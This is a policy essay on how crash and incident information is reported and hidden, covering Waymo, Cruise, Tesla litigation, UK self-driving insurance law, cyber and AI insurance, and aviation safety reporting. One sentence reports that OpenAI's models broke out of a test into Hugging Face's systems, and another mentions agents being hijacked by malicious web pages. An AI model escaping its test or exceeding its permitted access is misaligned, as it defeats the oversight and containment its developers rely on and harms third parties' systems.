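Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes the miles its cars drive without a human driver and compares their crash rate with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. In its data to June 2025, covering 96 million miles, its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than the human estimate, and 80% fewer involving any injury. That is still too few miles to conclude much about deaths alone. US drivers average roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have caused only about one over the same distance.

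The comparison also has to correct for differences in how many crashes get recorded. Waymo knows about nearly every collision, however minor, but people often do not report minor crashes to the police. NHTSA has estimated that police records miss about a third of injury crashes and 60% of those with only property damage. Waymo's researchers raise the human crash rate to allow for this, and the size of their correction affects the result. The correction matters least for the most serious crashes, which people almost always report.

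Outsiders can check part of this work because Waymo matches its crashes to the reports it must file with NHTSA. If Waymo left a reported crash out of its statistics, a researcher could find the omission. Researchers can get the number of crashes from these compulsory reports, but they rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven.

Insurance claims are another check, because the people making them have no reason to protect Waymo's reputation. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles and found nine claims for property damage and two for injuries. It would have expected 78 and 26 from human drivers over the same distance. The study was not fully independent, because Swiss Re did it with Waymo. Liability claims leave out crashes for which nobody sought payment from Waymo.

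Voluntary publication has a weakness that Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts: companies with good results have the most reason to publish them. Waymo's figures give no information about a competitor that keeps its miles secret. NHTSA could require miles from every robotaxi company with little added burden, because the companies already track their fleets. Level 2 miles would be harder to collect from carmakers whose vehicles send back little data.

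Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet led to a crash. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (July 2026) reported that Waymo had recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds to Waymo's mileage but not its crash count, so it slightly lowers the published crash rate. The order does not require Waymo to report such an incident either.

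### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that Cruise employees told NHTSA about the crash in a video call the following morning but did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written report, and its follow-up report ten days after the crash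 did not mention the dragging either.

The crash report left out the dragging of the pedestrian, which held the main lesson for other developers. Without it, the crash looked like one that even a good driver might not have avoided, because another car had thrown the pedestrian into the road. The dragging showed that Cruise's software could respond to a collision by driving on with someone under the car.

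California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24, saying that the cars were a danger to the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software behaved after a crash, and other developers learned about the fault from the recall notice.

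In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. The settlement also required it to give NHTSA data on its fleet and miles driven, which the general order does not require. In November 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false record. Prosecutors deferred the charge for three years on condition that Cruise set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

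### Which of these costs could deter hiding?

A cost deters hiding only if an honest company would have avoided it:

| Cost to Cruise | Could an honest report have avoided it? |
|---|---|
| Damages to the pedestrian | No, because she knew which car had dragged her |
| Recall of 950 cars | No, because the fault was real |
| Loss of the California permits | Perhaps in part |
| $1.5 million civil penalty | Yes |
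| $500,000 criminal fine | Yes |
| Dismissal of the employees responsible for the conduct | Yes |

The two fines came to $2 million. Under the reporting condition set out earlier, if a company in Cruise's position thinks there is a 90% chance that the truth will come out anyway, a $2 million penalty makes honesty cheaper only if an honest report would cost no more than $18 million. If the chance is 50%, the limit falls to $2 million. General Motors expected to save more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, by ending its robotaxi funding. A company that feared even a few weeks' suspension would have had little reason to worry about the fines.

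NHTSA's maximum penalty of $139 million is much larger, but it applies to a related series of violations, for which penalties accumulate daily. At the current rate, $1.5 million equals the penalty for 54 days of a single violation. Daily penalties work well against a company that withholds a report for years, but are less of a threat to one that leaves out a crucial sentence and expects the omission to be found within weeks.

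Losing its permits cost Cruise far more than the fines did, but how the threat of suspension affects reporting depends on why a regulator suspends a company. If California would have suspended Cruise for just as long after an honest report, the threat gave Cruise a reason to hide the dragging. If California would have let an honest company return once it had fixed the software, the extra months of suspension penalized Cruise for hiding it. A regulator can strengthen the incentive to report by announcing in advance that companies that report fully will face shorter suspensions.

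Personal consequences may deter more than company fines, because employees decide what goes into a report. The Justice Department gave Cruise credit because the employees it had identified as responsible no longer worked there. It also credited Cruise for publishing the findings of its internal investigation and sharing some legally privileged documents. Such credit encourages a company to be open once the authorities are investigating, but it comes too late to improve the first report.

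### The Benavides verdict

Lawsuits can reveal details that the order does not require companies to report. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. NHTSA issued its order two years later, so Tesla had no duty under it to report the crash.

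A central dispute in the case was over the Autopilot computer's record of the crash, which the claimants' lawyers wanted and Tesla said it did not have. A specialist working for the claimants then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent the record to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla found the record on its servers and said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything. The claimants used the data at trial to show what the car had detected before the impact.

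The tracing probability for the crash itself was close to one, since the police knew the driver and the car. Autopilot's part was much harder to establish without Tesla's records. The claimants succeeded because they had the power to demand documents, enough money to hire a specialist, and a computer that still held traces of the data. A victim with a smaller claim might have had to accept Tesla's first answer. The claimants also waited more than six years for a verdict, a delay that Britain's insurer-first rules for self-driving cars are meant to avoid.

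In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Nobody can tell how much of the $200 million, if any, reflected the missing data. If juries do punish companies for losing or withholding records, verdicts like this one could be a far stronger deterrent to hiding data than NHTSA's fines, though companies might also respond by recording less.

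Tesla appealed, and the case was before a federal appeals court in July 2026, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), an account of Electrek's reporting by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

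Most claims never produce this much public information, because the parties settle. In early July 2026, Claims Journal reported that Tesla had settled a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Full Self-Driving, its more advanced driver assistance system. After a settlement, other carmakers may learn little more about the crash than its entry in NHTSA's files, where the narrative may be redacted.

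## Compensation paid first by an insurer

The claimants in the Benavides case waited more than six years for a verdict and had to prove Autopilot's part in the crash with data that Tesla held. In Britain, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer of a self-driving car pay the victim first and lets it then claim the money back from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to investigate the software. The insurer may want to, but other developers could learn from its findings only if it shares them.

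### A claim under the 2018 Act

Suppose a self-driving car hits a cyclist, who suffers losses of £100,000. To claim from the car's insurer, the cyclist must prove that the car was driving itself on a road or other public place, that it at least partly caused the accident, and that the accident caused the losses. The car must be insured and must be on a government list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. The cyclist does not have to prove that the software was defective or that anyone was careless.

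A car counts as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, which rules out Level 2 systems. The cyclist may therefore still need to find out from the car's records whether the system was on. If a person was driving, the cyclist has to prove that the driver was negligent.

The insurer pays for death and injury, and for property damage up to the legal limit for compulsory motor insurance. It does not pay for damage to the car itself, to goods the car was carrying for a fee, or to property in the insured person's care. The cover includes the insured person, so an owner injured by their own car can claim.

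| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The cyclist was 20% responsible | The insurer pays £80,000 |
| The owner had altered the software against the policy's terms, and this caused the accident | The insurer pays the cyclist and may recover the money from the owner |
| The owner had not installed an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety, and this caused the accident | The same |
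| The owner was the person hurt in either of the last two cases | The policy may exclude or limit the payment |
| The accident was wholly due to the person in charge letting the car drive itself when it should not have | The insurer owes that person nothing but still pays the cyclist |

The Act sets no deadline for payment, so an insurer can still dispute the cause or the amount. But the cyclist has to claim against only one party, which can afford to pay and cannot avoid liability by showing that everyone was careful.

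The insurer can claim against others once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what it owes the cyclist. Anyone else who was liable to the cyclist is then liable to the insurer to the same extent, so the insurer must usually prove a defect or carelessness to recover from the manufacturer. If the insurer recovers more than it agreed or was ordered to pay, the cyclist gets the difference.

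### What recourse can reveal

An insurer that wants its money back needs the car's logs, which may show what the sensors detected, how the software responded and which version was running. It also has more reason than a single victim to pay for an investigation, because the same fault may cause many of the claims it covers. In an invented example, one fault has caused 40 accidents, each with losses of £10,000. An investigation costs £30,000 and has a 50% chance of proving a defect, in which case the manufacturer must repay every claim.

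| Who investigates | Claims held | Expected recovery | Worth £30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One victim | 1 | £5,000 | No |
| One of eight insurers with equal shares | 5 | £25,000 | No |
| One insurer with every claim | 40 | £200,000 | Yes |

The eight insurers could solve their problem by splitting the bill. Each would pay £3,750 for an expected recovery of £25,000. But they would first have to compare their claims and notice that they were all paying for the same fault.

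If manufacturers expect insurers to investigate, they also have less to gain from hiding a fault, because the tracing probability is higher.

However, the part of the Act on insurers does not require them to tell anyone what they learn. An insurer can keep its findings private and use them to set more accurate premiums than its competitors can. It can also settle privately with the manufacturer, which may pay extra for silence, as it might when settling with the first of many victims. The two might agree that the manufacturer will repay a fixed share of every claim, such as 60%, to save the cost of investigating any. If the same corporate group makes and insures the cars, recourse only moves money within the group.

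A victim who has been paid also has less reason to sue or talk to the press. The Act still allows the cyclist to sue the manufacturer directly, but most people in that position would gain little by doing so. Insurer-first compensation could therefore lead to fewer trials like the one that exposed Tesla's missing crash record. Whether the public learns more or less depends on what insurers do with the logs.

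### Inspectors who do not assign blame

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for another source of information by requiring the government to appoint inspectors. Their job is to find out what causes incidents involving self-driving vehicles and to reduce the risk of more, not to decide who was to blame. They may investigate near misses as well as crashes, because their powers cover any incident with the potential to cause damage.

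Inspectors can demand logs, order a company to leave evidence untouched and search its premises, usually with a warrant. They can insist on interviewing a witness before the police do. Anyone who deliberately obstructs them or knowingly misleads them on an important point faces up to two years in prison.

The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) separate the inspectors' investigations from enforcement. A regulator monitors the vehicles, looks into traffic offences and imposes sanctions, while the inspectors publish non-binding recommendations. The regulator relies heavily on what companies tell it, so the Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or to give false information about safety. The government's legal advisers had recommended an investigation unit for serious, complex and high-profile collisions. Knowledge of more ordinary crashes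 would depend largely on insurers.

An inspector's report could be very useful to an insurer seeking recourse. It may contain findings from which a reader can infer blame, although the inspector is not allowed to give an opinion on it. The Act allows ministers to decide by regulation whether a court may admit as evidence the report and the information and physical evidence that inspectors collect.

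Inspectors commit an offence if they disclose information without legal authority, and so does anyone who passes on what an inspector gave them. Both have a defence if the company that supplied the information agreed to its release. These limits do not cover the manufacturer's own copy of its logs, so an insurer could still demand that copy in a lawsuit. If ministers keep the inspectors' reports out of court, that will be a form of evidence protection, and the insurer will have to repeat some of the inspector's work.

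There is very little experience under either Act. The list of self-driving vehicles was still empty when Parliament passed the 2024 Act, and the government does not have to review the insurance rules until two years after the first list appears. Under the 2024 Act, ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect, and inspectors can investigate only incidents connected with an authorised vehicle. In 2025, the government said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable the authorisation scheme has not started and inspectors have had no incidents to investigate.

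### No-fault compensation for patients

Health care has a longer record of paying victims without first establishing blame. New Zealand's public accident scheme has covered injured patients since 1974 and generally bars them from suing for the same losses. Sweden introduced patient insurance in 1975, and Denmark did so in 1992. Both schemes pay mainly for injuries that better care could have avoided, without requiring patients to show negligence.

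Denmark needed another law besides no-fault compensation to bring failures into the open. In 2004, 12 years after compensation began, it gave health workers a national duty to report adverse events and protected them from punishment for what they reported. The reports that followed cannot be credited to the compensation scheme alone, and the need for a second law suggests that fear of lawsuits was not the main obstacle to reporting.

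New Zealand's experience is also hard to interpret. Until 2005, patients could often get compensation only by showing a medical error, so doctors who supported a claim risked admitting fault. Parliament then removed that requirement, and claims rose. But the change also made more injuries eligible, so the rise is not proof that doctors became more candid. Even without the threat of a lawsuit, doctors may still fear complaints, disciplinary hearings or the loss of colleagues' respect.

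Insurers can also produce useful data under a fault-based system. Trout and colleagues describe the Closed Claims Project, which American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers began after premiums rose in the 1970s. Insurers shared confidential claims files, researchers looked for patterns in them, and doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices got 15–25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

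Better equipment and training probably explain part of this improvement. Still, the project worked in a country where patients had to prove negligence. Its insurers agreed to open their files to researchers, which the British Act does not require motor insurers to do.

### Cyber insurers and the lawyers they appoint

A motor insurer seeking recourse benefits from proof that the manufacturer was at fault. A cyber insurer, by contrast, often loses money when the company it insures is shown to have been careless, because its coverage includes fines and damages that the company may owe to others after a breach.

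Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons Lost*, studied what happens to information after a breach. They interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people who worked in insurance, then asked practitioners to check the findings. A company that discovers a breach is asked to call its insurer's hotline, which a law firm usually answers. The law firm recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list. The lawyer often hires the investigator on the company's behalf, mainly to keep the findings confidential.

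Either of two protections in US law can keep a forensic report out of discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers a lawyer's communications with consultants whose help the lawyer needs to give legal advice. Work-product immunity covers material that lawyers or their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Courts do not always accept that these protections apply, so lawyers also limit what investigators write down.

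Most participants in the study discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or recommending repairs in writing. When investigators did write a report, some lawyers suggested changes that obscured the root cause of the breach and what could have prevented it. Lawyers typically advised against sharing written findings with regulators or even with the insurer, which relied on spoken reports. An insurer could therefore pay for an investigation and choose the law firm that directed it without ever seeing written results.

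*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) describes the damage to the breached company itself. Lawyers often told investigators not to recommend better defences, restricted their direct contact with the client, and insisted on investigators who did not know the client's network well. The practice began with thefts of personal data, where lawsuits were a large part of the cost, and then spread to ransomware attacks, where lawsuits were less common.

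These accounts describe what people do, but they do not measure how many later breaches better records would have prevented. Insurers' involvement also had benefits, including the discounts of about 30% they negotiated from investigators. One participant pointed out that companies in a crisis benefit from a team that has already agreed on prices and worked together.

The secrecy eventually hurt insurers too. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, says most companies did not report attacks such as ransomware because they feared lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation. The first cyber insurers therefore struggled to work out how often attacks happened and how much they cost.

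Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting the confidentiality of an investigation whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. Engineers could then write frankly about a failure, and outsiders would still get the facts they need to hold the company to account. For an AI agent, those facts might include its model version, permissions and actions.

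An insurer of AI agents could copy either the cyber model or the older general liability model, in which the insurer typically appoints a lawyer only after someone sues. Under the older model, engineers have some time to investigate before lawyers get involved.

### The market for AI insurance

Insurer-first compensation requires insurers that are willing to cover the risk. Most current insurance for AI agents is unintentional. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that do not mention AI but may still cover its failures. An insurer that has not noticed it is covering agents does not charge for the risk or collect data on it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey of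 businesses, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general policies. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, more than 60 US insurers have filed for such exclusions. State regulators have reportedly approved over 80% of requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a claimant alleged that AI was involved. Some insurers may never use the exclusions they have obtained, and AIG says it has no current plans to.

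Specialist policies exist, but their limits are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for failures such as false or inaccurate output. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs several of the people who wrote Trout's report, offers up to $50 million. AXA XL's AI cover is open to companies that develop or deploy their own models but not to those that use a service such as ChatGPT. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks.

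Munich Re's policy comes closest to paying without a dispute over fault. The insurer and the customer agree on a target, such as a maximum error rate, and the insurer pays if the system misses it. Someone must therefore keep measuring errors, including those that never lead to a lawsuit. But the policy pays the company that uses the AI, and people harmed by that use still have to bring their own claims.

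Recourse against AI developers would also be weaker than recourse against carmakers. The cyclist in the earlier example had no contract with the car's manufacturer, but a business that uses an AI agent usually has one with the developer. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and that Anthropic and others have similar terms. If an insurer paid PocketOS $500,000 for its own losses, and PocketOS had paid the developer $10,000 in that period, an insurer bound by the cap could recover at most $10,000. An investigation costing $30,000 would then not be worthwhile even if it were certain to succeed. Car rental companies that lost bookings did not sign that contract, so the cap might not bind them, but they would still need a legal claim against the developer.

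A victim with no contract may find it hard to obtain the logs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the models had done, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

### Four proposals from CSIS

CSIS wants governments to make AI easier to insure:

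| Proposal | How it would work | What people would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency | Voluntary anonymous reports with legal protection, and compulsory reports of severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure | How often failures happen and what they cost |
| Working group of state and federal officials | Recommends how broad exclusions should be, and sets a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI | Which AI risks businesses cannot insure |
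| Federal backstop for catastrophes | The government pays only after private insurance and an industry fund have run out | Little directly |
| Licensed independent verifiers | Check companies' AI systems and safeguards against agreed standards | How policyholders use and control AI |

The database comes first because the other proposals need its data. CSIS argues that companies can share reports of AI incidents more freely than reports of cyberattacks, since a hacker can't use a report that an AI system invented a medical code. This is a good argument for ordinary errors, but a report explaining how a malicious web page took control of an agent could help other attackers do the same.

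The market may not need this much help. CSIS cites the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims and expect a specialist market to develop as it did for cyber risk. CSIS replies that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and adds that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred. But CSIS also repeats a warning from Trout and colleagues that even an unused backstop could make insurers and developers less careful. Trout and colleagues see evidence of this in the US backstop for terrorism.

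### What insurers need to know

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, gives the fullest account of what insurers would have to collect. They want each incident record to give the model and product version, the type of harm, the estimated loss and any known root cause. It should also include any available forensic evidence, such as logs of the tools the agent used and transcripts with private details removed.

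Before selling a policy, an insurer would test the agent and examine the company's safeguards. It would repeat the tests during the policy, because a company may change its agents several times before renewal. Trout and colleagues also propose basing premiums partly on how much a customer uses AI, much as some car insurers track driving. The model provider would supply the usage figures, giving the insurer the exposure data that public records of agent failures lack.

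After a major claim, the insurer could demand a structured forensic report before it settled. This would counteract the reluctance to record causes that lawyers brought to cyber insurance, since a company that refused would risk losing its payout. However, a victim's lawyer might obtain the report, so companies might prefer an insurer that did not ask for one. Something similar happened in cyber insurance, where a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Wolff, cited by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than on how well they enforced security.

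Competition also discourages insurers from pooling what they know. US competition law allows them to share claims data, but each hopes to profit from knowing more than the others. Trout and colleagues think hoarding data makes less sense for AI, because the technology changes so fast that old data soon loses its value. A shared database would go out of date for the same reason, and an insurer that received a report a year after a failure might learn about a model that nobody was using any more.

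They conclude that governments will have to require some disclosure. Insurers see only the failures that lead to claims, so they don't learn about near misses, losses too small to claim for, or harms that nobody traces to AI. Insurers can add detail about failures someone has already noticed, but they are poorly placed to discover others.

### Few claims, or thousands at once

In 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged that generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of whether a risk is insurable. A CSIS paper gives two different lists of the three, but both include the size of the largest possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about its customers.

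The loss records so far are too few and too varied for insurers to set reliable prices. CSIS gives a range from 812 Canadian dollars, for an Air Canada chatbot's mistake, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a settlement. It attributes both losses to AI systems confidently producing false content, but the Anthropic case was about copyright. Sorting losses by cause would narrow the range but leave even fewer cases in each group.

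Shared models create a harder problem. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. The table compares independent failures with failures that all come from a single shared model.

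| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Claims in a typical year | About 10 | None |
| Cost in a very bad year | About $20 million | $1 billion |

The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much money in reserve to survive the shared failure. It also learns much less before that failure happens. With independent failures, it has about ten claims a year to study and can raise premiums or demand better safeguards as it goes. With the shared failure, it will probably see no claims for decades, so it learns almost nothing about whether the true risk is 1% or 3% until the first claims arrive all together, when it is too late to adjust.

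Real faults will often fall between these extremes. If a new model version at first causes trouble for only a few customers, an insurer that covers several of them might spot the pattern before any one of them did. That advantage depends on how many of the affected customers it covers and whether other insurers share their claims data.

For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses that they cannot yet insure because too many customers could suffer them at once, such as those caused by a failure at the model provider. To enforce the exclusion, an insurer would still need logs to show that the fault began in the model. But once it had shown this, it would owe the customer nothing, so it would have no payment to recover from the developer and no financial reason to find out exactly what had gone wrong.

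## Aviation: protected reports and separate investigation

Aviation has systems for learning from near misses, which insurers rarely see. People who report their own errors get some protection from punishment, but airlines still have to compensate passengers they injure.

The American system grew out of a warning that one airline shared only with its own pilots. In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots reported the incident through United's new internal programme, and the airline warned its other pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake in the same place and hit the mountain, killing everyone on board.

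The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, wanted a national system that would pass such warnings between airlines. NASA's *ASRS* explains that the FAA expected pilots to distrust a system run by the agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA, which has no such power, to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

### A pilot's report, step by step

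Suppose air traffic control tells a pilot to stay at 10,000 feet, and the pilot descends to 9,000 by mistake, notices and climbs back. Nobody is hurt, but the pilot has broken a federal rule. The pilot can describe the event on a NASA form, which has a strip for the sender's name and contact details.

Two analysts read the report within five working days. They check whether it describes a crime, an accident or an urgent hazard, and may phone the pilot with questions. NASA then removes everything that could identify the pilot or anyone else involved, and returns the strip with a time stamp as proof that the pilot reported. It keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that NASA has never had a breach of confidentiality.

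The pilot gets two kinds of protection. One is evidence protection, because the FAA may not ask NASA for the report or use it in enforcement. The other is a limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the descent in another way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke the rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
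- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

| What the pilot reports | Who learns the pilot's name | Can the FAA still fine or suspend the pilot? |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation | NASA, until it returns the strip | No, if the pilot meets the other conditions |
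| A deliberate violation that is not a crime | NASA, until it returns the strip | Yes, using evidence from elsewhere |
| An accident | NASA, the FAA and the accident investigators | Yes |
| A crime | NASA, the FAA and the Justice Department | Yes |

Neither protection removes anyone's duty to pay damages.

The reporting condition set out earlier helps explain why pilots report even though they face no fine for staying silent. Suppose a pilot counts a suspension as a loss of 10, and the FAA has a 30% chance of finding out from another source. Confessing to the FAA would mean a loss of 10, while staying silent would mean an average loss of 3. A report to NASA does not make discovery more likely, and it removes the threat of suspension, so the pilot loses only about half an hour to paperwork.

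If the chance of discovery is only 1%, the expected penalty for staying silent is just 0.1, so immunity gives the pilot almost no reason to report. Confidentiality still makes reporting safe, but the pilot's reason to report has to be a wish to help others. Immunity therefore encourages reporting most when someone else might have detected the error anyway.

### Ten thousand reports a month

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the usual intake at more than 10,000 reports a month and the total since 1976 at over 2.3 million. Anyone involved in aviation can report, including mechanics, flight attendants and drone operators.

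Many reports describe events that would never have led to a lawsuit. In NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), the first officer of an MD-11 airliner recounts an automatic landing in good conditions. At 20 to 30 feet above the runway, the autopilot abruptly pitched the nose down and disconnected. The aircraft bounced, the crew flew around for another attempt, and an inspection found no damage. The first officer did not think the crew had exceeded any limits but reported the event so others would know. NASA does not verify such accounts.

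When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. In April 2026, it received 9,881 reports and sent 52 alerts. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* includes an alert from 2023 about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met the standards but the markings could be hard to make out in bad weather. It said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not think the area was in use.

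NASA cannot order anyone to make a change. According to NASA (2013), 27% of responses to its alerts reported action taken because of the alert, and another 11% reported action that had begun before the alert arrived. NASA also says reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential activities during critical phases of flight.

### Reports that go through the airline

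Most reports now reach NASA through airlines. In its *Supporting Statement*, filed in 2025, NASA expects up to 126,000 aviation reports a year, including 107,100 forwarded by airlines from their own systems. Many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program, in which employees report to their employer and the FAA together.

In such a programme, a committee reviews each report. It has one member from the airline, one from the FAA and one from the union, if there is one. The members try to agree on whether to accept the report and what to do about it. If they cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report.

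According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the FAA takes no action against an employee whose report the committee accepts, and the airline may not use the report to discipline the employee. The employee may have to complete extra training and loses this protection if they don't. A report to NASA gives weaker protection from the FAA, which can still put a violation on the pilot's record.

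The committee excludes reports of reckless or intentional violations and reports that appear to involve crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsification. The FAA may use the whole of these latter reports as evidence. For other excluded reports, it may use only basic facts, such as the flight number and the apparent violation, to start its own investigation.

The committee can also recommend changes to the airline's procedures. The airline may refuse, but the programme's database must record the refusal and the reason. This record helps the FAA check whether the airline learns from its reports, but it would also interest a lawyer for an injured passenger.

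Under Title 49 of the US Code, the FAA may not publish these reports unless it has removed the identities of the people and companies that submitted them. A claimant can still seek them from the airline, and US trial courts have disagreed about whether the airline must hand them over. In 1997, a court recognised a limited privilege for such reports in litigation over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. Another court refused to recognise one in 2008, in litigation over a Comair crash in Kentucky.

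These programmes mainly protect individual employees. If a report reveals a violation by the airline itself, the FAA may handle it under a separate disclosure programme, which is also open to manufacturers. Under that programme, the FAA forgoes civil penalties when a company identifies, reports and corrects its own violation.

NASA warns that fear of liability can distort investigations inside a company even when employees have some immunity. A company may also suppress information that would make it look bad or help its competitors. If it does not share its reports nationally, crews at other airlines will miss the warning, as the TWA crew did.

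### Flight data

Both kinds of report depend on someone noticing an error and choosing to describe it, but flight-data monitoring does not. An airline collects data such as speed and rate of descent from ordinary flights, and software flags unusual flights. The airline also knows how many flights it has checked, so it has the exposure data that voluntary reports lack.

The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001) bars the agency from using data from an airline's program in enforcement against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. To qualify under the rule, the airline needs an FAA-approved plan and must send the agency summary statistics and tell it about each correction. If the airline does not fix a problem that the data reveal, the FAA can withdraw its approval, which ends the protection.

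Airlines and pilots' associations had told the FAA that they would not continue monitoring without binding protection. This suggests that fear of punishment mattered to them, but it was also a bargaining position. Airlines had taken part in a trial programme since 1995, six years before the rule. The rule also left the fear of private lawsuits unresolved, because it does not mention them. AVweb's *FOQA* lists discovery in civil litigation among the reasons for resistance to monitoring.

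### Investigators who do not assign blame

Serious accidents go to investigators whose job is to prevent future accidents. The international rules are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The country where the accident happened usually leads the investigation, and other countries connected to it, such as the one where the aircraft was built, may take part. The *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, says that any proceedings to assign blame or liability must be separate from the investigation.

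According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), investigators produce a preliminary factual report within 30 days and publish a final report within 12 months. If they miss the 12-month deadline, they issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident. A lawsuit can take many years and end in a secret settlement, so other airlines would often learn much less if they had to rely on the courts.

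The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a court struck the report and the parts of an expert's statement that drew on it.

But eCFR's *Definitions*, a page of the federal regulations, limits this bar to the report that contains NTSB's conclusions, including the probable cause. A court may admit the investigators' factual reports, so a bereaved family can use their record of the aircraft's speed and altitude. The family still needs its own expert to argue that the airline was careless. Britain's law on self-driving vehicles, by contrast, lets ministers decide whether a court may see the inspectors' report.

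Cockpit recordings have extra protection. A claimant can obtain one only if the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, and the court must stop the recording from circulating further.

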